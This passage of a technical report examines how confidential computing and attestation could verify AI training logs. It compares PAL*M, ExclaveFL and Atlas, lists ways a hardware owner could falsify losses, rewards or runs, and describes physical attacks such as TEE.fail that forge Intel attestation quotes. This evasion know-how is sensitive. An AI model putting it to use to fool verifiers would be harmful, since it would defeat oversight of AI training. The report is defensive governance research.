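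- **The training code is correct.** Training appears in the model as an abstract function that turns inputs into an output. Tamarin therefore says nothing about a bug in PyTorch, or about a line that subtracts 0.1 from the loss.
- **The approved image is the right one.** The proof shows that the owner really installed the software named in the quote, not that this software is acceptable.
- **The multiset hash identifies the data.** Tamarin takes this as given for data on disk. The researchers prove it by hand, by showing that anyone who supplied wrong records and reached the right product would have found two different collections with the same multiset hash.

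The first assumption matters most for a training metric because the link between GPU and CVM is the hardest for an outsider to check. PAL\*M's threat model also excludes side channels and physical attacks, including swapping GPUs by hand, which an owner has ample opportunity to try.

### ExclaveFL's records and graph

Guo and colleagues argue that evidence about training needs a TEE's protection against changes but not its secrecy. Their "exclave" is an environment whose code and data the operator may read but not alter. No software inside it holds a secret, and a hardware key that software can't reach signs its reports. This suits the present problem because a verifier has no reason to hide the training data and weights from the machine owner, who already knows them.

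ExclaveFL applies the idea to federated learning. It splits each round of training into tasks, runs each task in a separate exclave, and produces a signed record of each. Suppose two hospitals train a model together. In each round, hospital A's first record lists the shared model and its own dataset as inputs and an updated model as output. Its second record lists that update as input and, as output, a copy with random noise added to protect patients' privacy. A third record shows the coordinator averaging both hospitals' noisy updates, and a fourth shows it applying the average to the shared model.

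An auditor joins the records into a graph by drawing a line wherever one record's output hash equals another's input hash. If hospital A skips adding noise, the line runs directly from its training record to the averaging record. If the coordinator drops hospital B's contribution, the averaging record has one input too few. The auditor can detect these deviations without seeing any patient data.

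The same structure could also be used to trace rewards, although Guo and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. A grader could produce its own record, listing the model's answers as input and the scores as output. The training record would then include those scores among its inputs. A mean reward of 0.64 could be traced to its source even if the grader ran on another company's servers, provided those servers could produce such records.

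ExclaveFL could record the loss as another output of the training task, but it produces one record per task in each round, and the experiments had only ten rounds. Each recorded loss would therefore summarize a long stretch of local training. A single step, such as step 12,000, would get its own record only if the developer made every step a separate task, which would require hashing the weights each time.

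### What the ExclaveFL tests used

Real exclaves would need AMD to change its firmware, so Guo and colleagues tested a substitute. A virtual TPM inside each CVM signs the records with a key that AMD's coprocessor endorses at launch. That key sits in memory on the main processor, which also runs programs the owner controls, and the researchers acknowledge that the key could still leak. Their experiments therefore support the claims about speed and the graph, but don't test the central security claim that there is no signing secret for software to leak.

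GPUs raise a further problem that the paper doesn't discuss. The encrypted session between a CVM and an H100 depends on keys in the CVM's memory. An owner who can read that memory, as the exclave model allows, could presumably use the keys to replace the loss on its way from the GPU. An integrity-only design for GPU training would need another way to protect that link. The signed records also contain no GPU report, so an auditor can't tell from them which accelerator did the work.

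The largest model in the tests was GPT-2, trained by four participants with one H100 each. Across six models, ExclaveFL reduced training throughput by less than 12% compared with ordinary virtual machines. GPT-2's throughput fell by just under 10%. Running the same software in CVMs without any records accounted for about 4 percentage points of that drop.

The complete GPT-2 job took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721. Of the extra 1,176 seconds, 697 went into coordinating tasks and moving models between separate CVMs. Signatures added a negligible amount, at about 4 milliseconds each. Keeping all the tasks in one CVM would avoid much of the traffic between CVMs, but a compromised task could then interfere with the others.

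### Atlas and the missing GPU

Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues, covers a wider range of activities in less detail. It tracks a model from data preparation through training and testing to release. A small program runs alongside each stage, hashes its inputs and outputs, and signs a record with a key generated in an Intel TDX environment. Each record includes the hashes of the records for the stage's inputs, so a verifier can trace a released model back to the original data.

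The records then go into an append-only public log, where nobody can remove an entry without being noticed. This would help against an owner who tries several runs and hides the failures, although the owner could still choose not to submit a record.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT (a language model from 2018) and a model that ranks search results. They report that training slowed by less than 8% and call their performance tests preliminary.

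Atlas's evidence does not cover GPU execution, according to Chantasantitam and colleagues. Spoczynski and colleagues themselves describe attestation of GPUs and other accelerators as an integration challenge. The omission matters because the GPU does nearly all the arithmetic in a large run. If the owner replaced the GPU's results with weights from an earlier model, the companion program would hash those weights correctly and sign a record linking them to the declared data and code. The record would correctly identify the file that came out of the training stage but would be wrong about how it was produced.

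Chantasantitam and colleagues also criticize Atlas for hashing whole files. The training program may read a file from disk again long after the companion program hashed it, and the owner could change the file in between. PAL\*M avoids this problem by hashing each record as it is read.

Spoczynski and colleagues observe that experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases and Kubeflow Pipelines typically provide unauthenticated metadata. Their prototype collects information through Kubeflow and signs it. The signature would protect a logged loss from later changes but would not show where it came from.

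### The four systems side by side

| System | What it signs | How often | Hardware | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Hashes of data, settings, architecture and final model; separately, a model's accuracy | Once per operation | Intel SGX, without a GPU | Classifiers with up to 14.7 million parameters |
| PAL\*M | Hashes of data, settings, architecture, tokenizer and final weights, with a GPU token; separately, an evaluation score | Once per operation | Intel TDX and one H100 | Training with 124 million parameters; fine-tuning with 8 billion |
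| ExclaveFL | Hashes of each task's code, inputs and outputs | Once per task in every round | AMD SEV-SNP with a virtual TPM, and H100s for the language models | Four participants training a model with 124 million parameters |
| Atlas | Hashes of files before and after each stage, with details of the system | Once per stage | Intel TDX, with no evidence from a GPU | Fine-tuning of BERT and a search-ranking model |

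The slowdowns reported for PAL\*M and ExclaveFL aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ. PAL\*M's figures compare two runs inside a TDX machine, while ExclaveFL's compare a protected run with an unprotected one.

None of the four prototypes signs a running series of loss or reward values. Two systems from earlier sections do part of this. Liu and Sharma's chain has an entry for every step, but the entries describe weights and data. AIBoMGen signs training metrics, but with a key that the platform's operator controls.

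Of these prototypes, PAL\*M would need the smallest change to sign a loss curve. Adding a new kind of proof to it takes only another script in the CVM, so its training function could treat the complete log as a second output and hash it with the final weights. One quote would then tie all the loss values to the declared data, settings and model. To detect an owner discarding a disappointing run, the system would also need the logging protocol's periodic quotes and live nonces, and the combination would still need testing on more than one server.

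## What software tampering a verifier can detect

A developer that runs training on its own servers can follow the logging protocol, send the verifier a complete log with a valid quote for every ten minutes of training, and still make that log misleading in many ways. This section considers only software attacks, in which the developer may fully control the host but does not open the servers or probe their wiring. Guo and colleagues assume a similarly powerful owner and aim only to detect cheating, because an owner can always shut down a run or withhold its evidence.

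### Edited records and replaced programs

Editing a signed record is the easiest falsification to catch, because the chain head no longer matches the attestation quote. The developer can therefore keep the log on its own disks. However, the check covers only the log. A chart in a public report could still smooth the curve or leave out a sudden jump, and a reader would have to compare it with the signed records to notice.

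An owner might instead replace the agent with a version that subtracts 0.1 from every loss. Chantasantitam and colleagues consider a similar attack on PAL\*M, in which the host loads a system image with a backdoor. The quote then contains a measurement that the verifier doesn't recognize. If the owner attaches a GPU that lacks confidential mode, the GPU's report is missing from the evidence.

A verifier can detect a wrong measurement only if it knows the expected value. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a security company's attempt to calculate the expected values for a Google Cloud machine with TDX and an H100. The calculated value for one run-time register matched exactly. Google's tool reproduced MRTD, although part of the firmware's source code is not public. The testers did not calculate RTMR[0] in advance because its value varies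 more between starts. CENSUS advises customers to compare these fields themselves rather than rely on a verification service's verdict. The verdict also includes a debugging flag, and a verifier should reject any CVM with debugging enabled, since a debugger could change the loss in memory.

### An unmodified agent and an unmeasured script

Suppose the agent matches its reference value, but the owner copies the training script, a Python file, into the CVM after launch. The quote identifies the firmware, the kernel, the agent and the Python interpreter, but not the script, because the interpreter's hash is the same whatever file it runs.

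At step 12,000, the model's real loss is 2.41. The owner has added a line to the script that subtracts 0.1 from the loss before passing it to the agent. The agent receives 2.31, adds it to the chain and obtains a quote. The verifier accepts the wrong loss because the chain head matches, the nonce is fresh, the registers have their expected values and all the GPU reports are in order.

The signature proves only that something inside the CVM supplied the value 2.31. A script that trains no model, but calculates a smooth curve and submits a value from it every five seconds, would produce equally good evidence while the GPUs were idle.

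Letting the agent copy the loss directly from GPU memory wouldn't help much, because the script also chooses the kernels that write to that memory. Evidence about the path a program took through its code is also limited, since two training runs could follow identical paths and still produce different models, as Guo and colleagues point out.

An auditor can at least identify which numbers have no signed record of their origin. In Guo and colleagues' graph of signed records, the value 2.31 would appear as an input to the agent, but no record would list it as an output. The number may still be correct, but the auditor should treat it as the developer's unsupported claim.

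If the agent hashes the script into RTMR[3] before starting it, the owner can't swap scripts unnoticed, and an auditor who reads the script will find a line that subtracts 0.1 from the loss. The owner could still mislead the verifier through the script's settings. Many training programs can ignore selected tokens when they calculate the loss, for instance to leave out the user's half of a conversation. If the owner marks the hardest tenth of the tokens as ignored, an approved script will correctly calculate a misleadingly low loss, so the verifier also needs to know which tokens were counted.

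### Data and settings changed during the run

An owner might also change the data after the agent has recorded the data's fingerprint. ExclaveFL's Merkle trees detect a change made while the program is reading the dataset, and a change between rounds puts a different dataset hash in the next record. Settings also need to be checked for changes, but engineers often have good reasons to adjust a learning rate during a run, so the agent should record each change instead of rejecting it.

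These checks can't detect data that was already bad when it was hashed. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude datasets poisoned before training begins, but an auditor can still verify that a developer applied a promised filter by checking that the training task read the output of the measured filtering program. Filtering abusive text from each participant's data took 257 seconds and added about 2% to the GPT-2 job. A developer could use the same method to prove that it had run a filter for benchmark questions, though an auditor couldn't tell from the record how many questions the filter missed.

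### Replayed, forked and missing records

A verifier can detect a replayed quote because it contains the wrong nonce. Forking a run is harder to rule out because the host controls when a CVM runs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's design, assumes that a hostile hypervisor can pause, resume, snapshot and migrate a CVM at will.

An owner could save a checkpoint at step 11,880, start a second CVM from it, and pass the verifier's next nonce to both machines. Ten minutes later, the owner would have two valid quotes for steps 11,881 to 12,000 and could submit the one with the lower losses. Those losses would be real, but the owner would have used twice the recorded computation.

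The protocol's restart rule exposes frequent forking, because the second CVM must begin its chain with a restart record. If the owner forked the run every ten minutes and chose the second machine half the time, a three-week log would contain about 1,500 restarts. Restarts from one fork a day could pass for ordinary crashes. Copying a live CVM would leave no restart record, so the verifier relies on the processor to prevent it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) reports that Intel's rules for moving a CVM between servers allow only one copy to run at a time.

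Dropped records break the chain unless they come after the last quote. A crash could also explain a gap there, so the owner and the verifier should agree in advance how many late quotes are acceptable.

The verifier's nonces expose a slowed clock, but the owner controls when they reach the agent. Suppose the verifier sends two nonces 600 seconds apart and accepts a quote up to 30 seconds after each. The owner could delay one nonce and not the other, making the interval inside the CVM anything from 570 to 630 seconds, an error of up to 5%. Over a full day, the same 30 seconds is an error of only 0.03%. The verifier should therefore calculate throughput over long periods and by its own clock.

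### A decoy with valid signatures

An owner can also run the wrong training job without altering the log or any of the measured software. Suppose a developer declares a model with 100 billion parameters but trains a model with one billion on the attested servers. The loss values are real, and every signature is valid.

Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so a step of 4 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^18 operations for the declared model and 2.4 × 10^16 for the decoy. If the declared model needs five seconds per step, the decoy needs about 0.05 seconds at the same speed. The host could hide the difference by pausing the CVMs between steps, so the verifier has to rely on the recorded architecture and settings, as with PAL\*M's hashes.

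If the architecture, settings, data and number of steps all match, the owner has carried out the declared training, so the job is no longer a decoy in the ordinary sense. The only deception left would be to release a model from another run, which the logged hash of the finished weights would expose.

If the public can use the model only through a website, outsiders have no weights to hash. For this situation, PAL\*M provides a "proof of inference", a signed record of the hashes of a question, the model and the answer. The verifier can then check that the model behind the website came from the logged run. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds with this evidence and 227 seconds without it. The method can't help with a model that the developer uses only internally and never shows to a verifier.

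The owner could also load weights trained elsewhere and present the job as a fresh run. If the program generates its initial weights from a recorded random seed, an auditor can regenerate them and compare hashes. The auditor can also check the first loss value. An untrained model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens should start with a loss near ln(100,000), or about 11.5. If the logged loss starts at 2.5, the run almost certainly began with trained weights.

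### Runs that nobody logged

The developer might also train a second model on other machines without disclosing it. No check on the first log can reveal this, because a signed record proves that a computation took place at least once but doesn't rule out other runs.

If a developer has two data centers and every server in the first produces valid quotes, the verifier receives the same quotes whether the second is empty or being used to train a larger model without a logging agent. Requesting more quotes from the first data center wouldn't show which is the case.

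This limits what a verifier can conclude from a log about a legal threshold. A developer might log 9 × 10^25 operations, just under Illinois's threshold of 10^26, and perform another 3 × 10^25 elsewhere. If the extra training was on the same model, before or after the logged part, the verifier could detect it from the hashes of the initial and final weights. If it produced a separate model or consisted of failed experiments, the log would contain no evidence of it.

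To rule out hidden runs, the verifier would need a complete list of the developer's accelerators and evidence of what each one was doing, including the idle ones. Attestation can supply part of this, because GPU reports identify individual devices and show whether the developer has counted one GPU in two places. The reports would have to be frequent, since Gu and colleagues assume that an owner can detach a GPU from one CVM and assign it to another. No signature can show that the list is complete, so the verifier also needs outside evidence, such as sales records or inspections, and has to consider rented machines.

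### Rewards from outside the machine

In reinforcement learning, the owner can falsify the log without touching the agent, the script or the training GPUs. Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers to programming problems. The measured script sends them to a grading server, which passes 640, so the script records a mean reward of 0.64. If 100 of those 640 are wrong answers that the owner set the server to pass, the true mean is 0.54. The quote proves only that the script received these scores and averaged them correctly.

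This resembles the poisoned datasets that Guo and colleagues exclude, except that new scores arrive at every step, so no hash agreed before the run can cover them. What a verifier can do depends on where the grader runs:

- Unit tests and stored answers can often move into the CVM, where the agent hashes them along with the other settings.
- A grading model on the developer's other servers can run in a CVM of its own and produce its own signed records.
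- With an outside company's service, an encrypted connection identifies the company's server but not the program that chose the score. The company could sign each answer together with its score. The verifier would then have to trust the company and make sure the developer can't change the grading rules through its customer account.
- Human ratings are the hardest to check, because a signature can show which account submitted a rating but not whether the rater gave an honest opinion.

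If a measured script uses the same scores for training and for the log, false rewards will also teach the model that the 100 wrong answers were right. An owner who wants both a good model and a flattering log therefore has a reason to leave the grader alone. However, many training methods subtract the average reward of a group of answers before they update the model, so adding 0.1 to every score raises the logged reward without affecting training. If the agent records individual scores, an auditor will notice a pass worth 1.1 points, but a grader that gives scores on a continuous scale could hide the increase more easily.

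### Flaws in the protected environment

The checks on the agent and the script assume that the host can't compromise the CVM. According to Gu and colleagues, anyone who compromises it effectively defeats the GPU's protection too, because the CVM has full privileges to configure the GPU.

Security reviews have repeatedly found flaws in CVMs. Google Project Zero (2023), working with Google Cloud and Intel, confirmed ten vulnerabilities in TDX before its release. Version 1.5 of the TDX module added almost 35,000 lines of code. Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw in that version that let the host take over a CVM completely and four that leaked the module's memory. Intel has since fixed all five. A joint review of version 1.5 by Intel and Microsoft lists at least six vulnerabilities.

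Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include eight entries on CVMs between February 2024 and August 2026, two about Intel's TDX and six about AMD processors. The latest describes TDX flaws that could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks. In an earlier case, AMD reported that an administrator could load malicious microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a flaw that could let a hostile hypervisor erase a CVM's most recent changes to memory, which might include a logging agent's latest records.

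Swidowski and colleagues report no evidence that anyone exploited their findings against Google's customers. This gives a verifier little reassurance when the suspect owns the servers, because there would be no victim to report the attack.

Each trusted component has a security version number, which the vendor raises after fixing such a flaw. The attestation includes this number, and the verifier rejects any below a minimum it sets. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), an advisory on a flaw that could let an administrator compromise a CVM's integrity, gives a minimum firmware version of 29 for EPYC 7003 processors, 28 for the 9004 series and 5 for the 9005 series. Such minimums soon go out of date. Version 24 was enough to fix the microcode flaw in Google Cloud's February 2025 bulletin, but it is below the newer minimums for both the 7003 and 9004 series.

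Google installs the patches itself on the machines it rents out and usually tells customers they don't need to do anything, but a developer that runs its own servers decides when to install them, even though it is the party being checked. AMD released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 but did not publish the advisory until April 14, 2026, so for about four months an outside verifier had no public reason to require them. Even a prompt update protects only later records, and every log signed before the fixes depends on vulnerable firmware. Verifiers should keep the original quotes so that they can reassess them when new flaws are found.

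An owner might also run old firmware and claim that it is new. AMD designed the VCEK to prevent this. The chip derives it from a secret that it has hashed a different number of times for each patch level. In simplified form, the secret for patch level v is

s(v) = H^(255−v)(root secret)

The exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash. Firmware at level 29 receives the secret after 226 hashes, and firmware at level 28 receives it after 227. Firmware at level 29 can therefore calculate the level 28 secret with one more hash, but firmware at level 28 can't reverse a hash to obtain the level 29 secret.

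This defense fails if the root secret leaks. Shen and Qin (2026) show in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an administrator using only software can forge the patch level on EPYC Milan (the 7003 series), the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. A verifier who distrusts the machine's owner has good reason to refuse all logs from that generation.

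Vendors can also revoke a leaked key by listing its certificate as invalid, but only after somebody has discovered the leak.

*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues that known flaws should not stop researchers from using TEEs to prove their results genuine, but concedes that undiscovered flaws may exist. The argument is weaker for a large AI developer, which has more to gain than most academics from forging a log, and more engineers to look for a flaw.

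### Falsifications and checks

| Falsification | Check that catches it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a signed record | Recompute the chain head and compare it with the quote | Records since the last quote, and misleading charts |
| Replacing the agent | Compare the measurements with reference values | Firmware whose source is partly closed |
| Submitting invented numbers from an unmeasured script | None, though an auditor can see that the number has no signed source | Proof only that something inside the CVM supplied the number |
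| Choosing misleading settings for a measured script | Examine the recorded settings | Choices that nobody examines, such as ignored tokens |
| Changing the data during the run | Merkle tree and dataset hashes | Data that was bad before the first hash |
| Replaying an old quote | Fresh nonce from the verifier | Nothing, if the verifier chooses the nonce |
| Forking the run | Restart records, and the processor's rule against two live copies | Occasional forks that look like crashes |
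| Dropping records | Broken chain, and agreed deadlines for quotes | Missing final records with a plausible excuse |
| Misreporting time | Nonces and the verifier's own clock | Small errors from delayed nonces |
| Training a decoy | Hashes of the architecture, settings, data, and initial and final weights | Models that the developer uses only internally |
| Training on unlogged machines | None from attestation | The need for a complete inventory from other evidence |
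| Supplying false rewards | Signed records from the grader | Outside services and human ratings |
| Running outdated firmware | Minimum patch levels and revocation lists | Undisclosed flaws, and forged patch levels on EPYC 7003 |

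## What physical possession of the hardware changes

A developer that owns its servers can physically open them. The makers of the processors and GPUs mostly exclude this from their security claims.

### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD encrypt a CVM's memory, so a thief who removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere finds only scrambled data. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) calls this a passive attack, and calls tampering with a running server's circuits an active one. It notes that both companies explicitly exclude active attacks from the protection they promise. The confidential mode of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs is also not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues).

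The exclusion makes commercial sense in the cloud. A cloud company guards its buildings, and would lose far more if caught attacking its customers' machines than it could gain. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the move to CVMs essentially turned TEEs into a cloud-only technology that requires trusting the cloud provider.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects to excluding physical attacks from the threat model, writing that physical access is exactly the threat these enclaves are supposed to handle. Vendors have also made claims that conflict with the exclusion. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, quotes NVIDIA as claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". An auditor should rely on the published threat model instead of the marketing.

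For a training log, a threat model that excludes physical attacks leaves out those by the machine's owner, the party most likely to falsify the log. An intruder in a cloud data center has to get past the guards and leave before anyone notices, but the owner employs the guards and can take a server out of its rack for a month and record the absence as a repair.

### What the 2025 research established

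Researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs in the autumn of 2025. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected servers with DDR4 memory. The affected Intel processors were third-generation Xeons, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The third attack, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5 memory. It affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors.

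Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment for *TEE.fail* from secondhand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Even $170,000 would hardly deter a company that trains large models, and the lower cost means that the hardware's owner doesn't need a specialized laboratory.

The result for Intel is the most damaging to a signed log. Chuang and colleagues recovered a provisioning key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. This key certifies the quoting enclave's key in the certificate chain behind a TDX quote. Whoever has it can certify their own signing key and then sign any TDX quote they like, on any computer.

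An owner with such a key could invent a loss of 2.31 for step 12,000, fill in the expected measurement m and the verifier's fresh nonce, and sign the result. The chain head, registers and certificates would all pass the verifier's checks. Requiring a minimum patch level wouldn't help, because the key came from a fully patched machine. All four claims behind a signed metric would fail, including the claim that the hardware is genuine, because the owner could produce the quote without a TEE.

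A verifier can still count processors, because TDX quotes contain an identifier unique to each one. A log from 1,024 servers should show 1,024 different identifiers, so one stolen key would not be enough to impersonate the whole cluster. But the owner has all 1,024 processors and could extract a key from each, so counting them makes forgery more laborious but doesn't rule it out.

The AMD result is narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from software running inside a CVM, despite a Zen 5 feature that hides the CVM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor. They do not claim to have recovered the report key in AMD's coprocessor. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they also obtained attestation keys "in some cases", but the only ones Chuang and colleagues describe are Intel's.

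A logging agent's own signing key would be stored in the same kind of memory, which is another reason to obtain a hardware report for each batch of records. Even a report for each batch may not be safe enough, because the keys for the CVM's messages to the coprocessor are also stored in that kind of memory.

### A GPU report from another computer

Once Chuang and colleagues could forge Intel quotes, they presented a valid GPU report from a different computer as their own, without breaking the GPU's key. They tested this on dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX machines with confidential GPUs. An interface to a language model and a service for hosting programming notebooks both ran without any TEE protection while NVIDIA's attestation passed. The researchers say on their website, which Goodin quotes, that they don't own a GPU.

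The borrowed report worked because an NVIDIA report is not bound to a particular CVM. Putting the GPU report G into the CPU's quote, as in composite attestation, does not solve the problem. The verifier believes that G came from the attached GPU only because the measurement m identifies a driver that would have checked this. An owner who can write any m into a quote can include any G with it. Trusted I/O, in which the CPU helps authenticate the GPU, would have the same weakness, because the verifier still learns the outcome through the CPU's quote.

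A large developer has thousands of genuine GPUs, so it doesn't need to borrow a report. But forging CPU quotes would let it run unmeasured software between the GPUs and the log. For example, a script could subtract 0.1 from every loss while the GPUs trained normally and issued valid reports.

The formal proof of PAL\*M's protocol is still valid, but it assumes that the GPU and the CVM form one trusted unit and that the signing keys stay secret. TEE.fail shows that a machine owner can make both assumptions false, so a verifier can't rely on the proof without separate evidence that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

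### How the vendors responded

Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* explains that AMD also declined to fix a separate physical attack that could compromise a CVM's confidentiality and integrity.

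NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. This offers little assurance to a verifier of training logs, because TDX is the protection that failed and the suspect runs the physical controls. It may reassure someone who rents a GPU from a well-guarded cloud.

AMD has released a fix for at least one physical attack that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an issue that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security coprocessor. AMD released new firmware for several EPYC series in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense. Verifiers should require this update because the coprocessor holds the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. AMD lists a "Platform Info Bit" beside each fixed version, which presumably lets a verifier check for the update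 remotely.

### Stronger memory encryption

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption engine in its current processors through microcode, so fully repairing the weakness behind TEE.fail requires new hardware.

Some earlier Intel processors had stronger memory encryption. The first version of SGX, for personal computers, encrypted at most 256 MB, according to Goodin. That was little enough for the processor to encrypt the same data differently each time and to detect changes and replays. Servers need to encrypt a terabyte or more, so Intel switched to deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data into the same ciphertext under a given key, and dropped the integrity and replay protections.

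Restoring these protections on a server would slow it down. Intel told Goodin that a full solution involves "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership", and that it was still looking for a better balance. In the meantime, programmers can mix a changing random value into sensitive data so that it never looks the same twice in memory. This could help an agent hide a signing key but would not stop an owner from altering a loss value.

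### Removing secrets from memory

Integrity-only environments, such as ExclaveFL's exclaves, keep no secrets in software that an owner could steal. How far this helps depends on what a physical attacker does:

| Physical attack | Does an integrity-only environment help? |
|---|---|
| Reading a logging key from the CVM's memory | Yes, because there is no such key |
| Recovering Intel's provisioning key | Only if Intel moved it, and the quoting key, out of software and into separate hardware |
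| Changing a loss value or the program's code in memory | No |
| Running false code on the coprocessor that signs the records | No |
| Intercepting data between the CPU and GPU | No, because the encrypted session still needs a secret key |

The third row is the most serious. An exclave does not keep its memory secret, so its security depends entirely on the owner being unable to change that memory. Current server processors do not guarantee memory integrity against physical attacks, and the attack that AMD declined to fix could compromise integrity as well as secrecy. If the owner changed 2.41 to 2.31 in memory before the agent hashed the record, the hardware would sign the false value even though no key had leaked. To resist physical attacks by its owner, an exclave would need the integrity and replay protections that server processors dropped.

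### Tying a CVM to a data center

If the hardware can't resist physical attacks, the verifier might instead ask for evidence that the hardware is somewhere such attacks don't happen. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user currently has no way to tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

Rezabek and colleagues propose a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which gives what they call a Proof of Cloud. It combines the CVM's quote with evidence from a TPM whose certificate the data center operator has issued. The more demanding version is for a customer who rents a whole server and controls its host software:

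1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key K that works only while those two registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of K's public half.
3. The CVM puts the same hash into its TDX quote.
4. The verifier checks both sets of signatures and a fresh nonce, compares the hashes, and checks that the TPM's boot measurements agree with the CVM's registers.

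The operator's certificate shows which machine the TPM belongs to. The matching hashes and measurements show that the CVM runs on that machine. Without them, an owner could run the CVM at home and forward the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. The logging protocol's REPORTDATA is already full, but the agent could include the new hash in the value it computes there:

D = H(h(t) ‖ run identifier ‖ n ‖ H(K))

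Rezabek and colleagues tested a prototype on Google Cloud and on separate hardware, repeating each operation 500 times. A virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a quote and a physical one about 0.55 seconds. Checking the TPM's event log against its registers took another 0.2 seconds. TDX attestation took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on a local server. The researchers put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. The slowest figures add up to 1.85 seconds, about 0.3% of a ten-minute interval between quotes. The prototype supports only Intel's processors, because AMD's reports lack the run-time registers that the comparison needs.

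The DCEA paper proves that the protocol ties a confidential virtual machine (CVM) to its platform even if an attacker controls all the host software. Like the proof for PAL\*M, this proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. DCEA relies on the data center operator to prevent physical attacks and issue honest certificates, on the grounds that a cloud company would lose its reputation by cheating.

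That reasoning works if a developer rents its servers from an independent company and its employees can't reach them. It is weaker if the developer places its own servers in somebody else's building, where the developer's technicians may be free to open them. It fails completely if the developer runs the site, because the developer would then be certifying its own TPMs. The verifier already knows where the servers are in that case, but the developer it is checking controls physical access to them.

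Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements have the same limitation. The operator signs a token stating that a machine is in its inventory, and the verifier compares the machine's identifier with the one in the quote. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a colluding operator could move an endorsed machine elsewhere and keep passing the check until the token expired or someone corrected the inventory. DCEA depends on the operator's records in the same way.

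A verifier could also keep its own list of approved processors and reject all others. After learning of WireTap, Secret Network, a blockchain service, limited its network to known operators and stopped accepting new machines. For AI training, such a list would be useful only if someone other than the developer had custody of the listed processors.

### Seals, sensors and inspections

Rezabek and colleagues suggest that DCEA could be extended to servers on a company's own premises. An independent authority would certify the hardware, relying on tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. They compare this with Apple's hardware-integrity program for its private AI cloud. However, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that Apple's program doesn't allow independent verification.

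A tamper-evident enclosure, which is hard to open without leaving a trace, is more useful here than a tamper-resistant one, which is only hard to open, because the owner has plenty of time to get through a strong case but needs to keep the verifier from finding out. Harack and colleagues mention enclosures with physical unclonable functions, which use tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint that is very hard to copy. They also suggest inspecting an installation and then monitoring it with cameras and acoustic or electromagnetic sensors, though the sensor data could have its own vulnerabilities.

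Protection has to begin before the owner is alone with the hardware. Goodin reports that the TEE.fail equipment can be disconnected after the attack, so an inspector who later finds an ordinary-looking server can't conclude that its keys are still secret. The verifier's representatives would need to be present when the servers are installed, and would also want evidence of how the servers were handled after leaving the factory.

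Harack and colleagues propose "liveness pings", in which each device answers a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. Missing answers could reveal when an owner switched off a server to work on it. Attestation quotes taken every ten minutes would leave much longer gaps between checks. The pings are useful only while the keys are secret, because another computer with a copied key could answer in the server's place.

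Repairs make it harder to protect sealed servers from tampering at scale. If each of 1,024 servers needed one repair a year, someone would have to open about three enclosures a day. An inspector would have to attend each repair or check the server before sealing it again, and an owner who wanted more opportunities to tamper could report more faults.

Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Even if an inspector took a sample apart and found nothing wrong, the chips left in the servers might be different. The verifier therefore has to trust the manufacturer even if the seals are perfect.

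The trusted boundary could go around a group of servers instead of each chip. Simpler verification hardware at the edge of the enclosure would monitor what goes in and out, and both sides could inspect that hardware. This would also work for older GPUs that don't support attestation. But it is still a proposal, and Harack and colleagues expect the necessary equipment to take significant effort to build. They also warn that tamper protection is very difficult against a state with the time and money to break it. An AI developer has fewer resources than a major state, but it would have the enclosures in its own building for years.

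A developer willing to rent would probably find it easier to train in an independent company's data center than to seal thousands of its own servers. The operator would keep the developer's staff away from the hardware, and DCEA could use existing equipment to tie each log to that site.

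## What confidential computing costs and where it is available

A developer can move its training to an independent data center only if someone there rents out confidential GPUs in large enough groups. It will want to know how much confidential computing would slow the run. The slowdown also matters to a developer that stays on its own servers, which would accept it mainly to make its training verifiable.

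### Where the time goes

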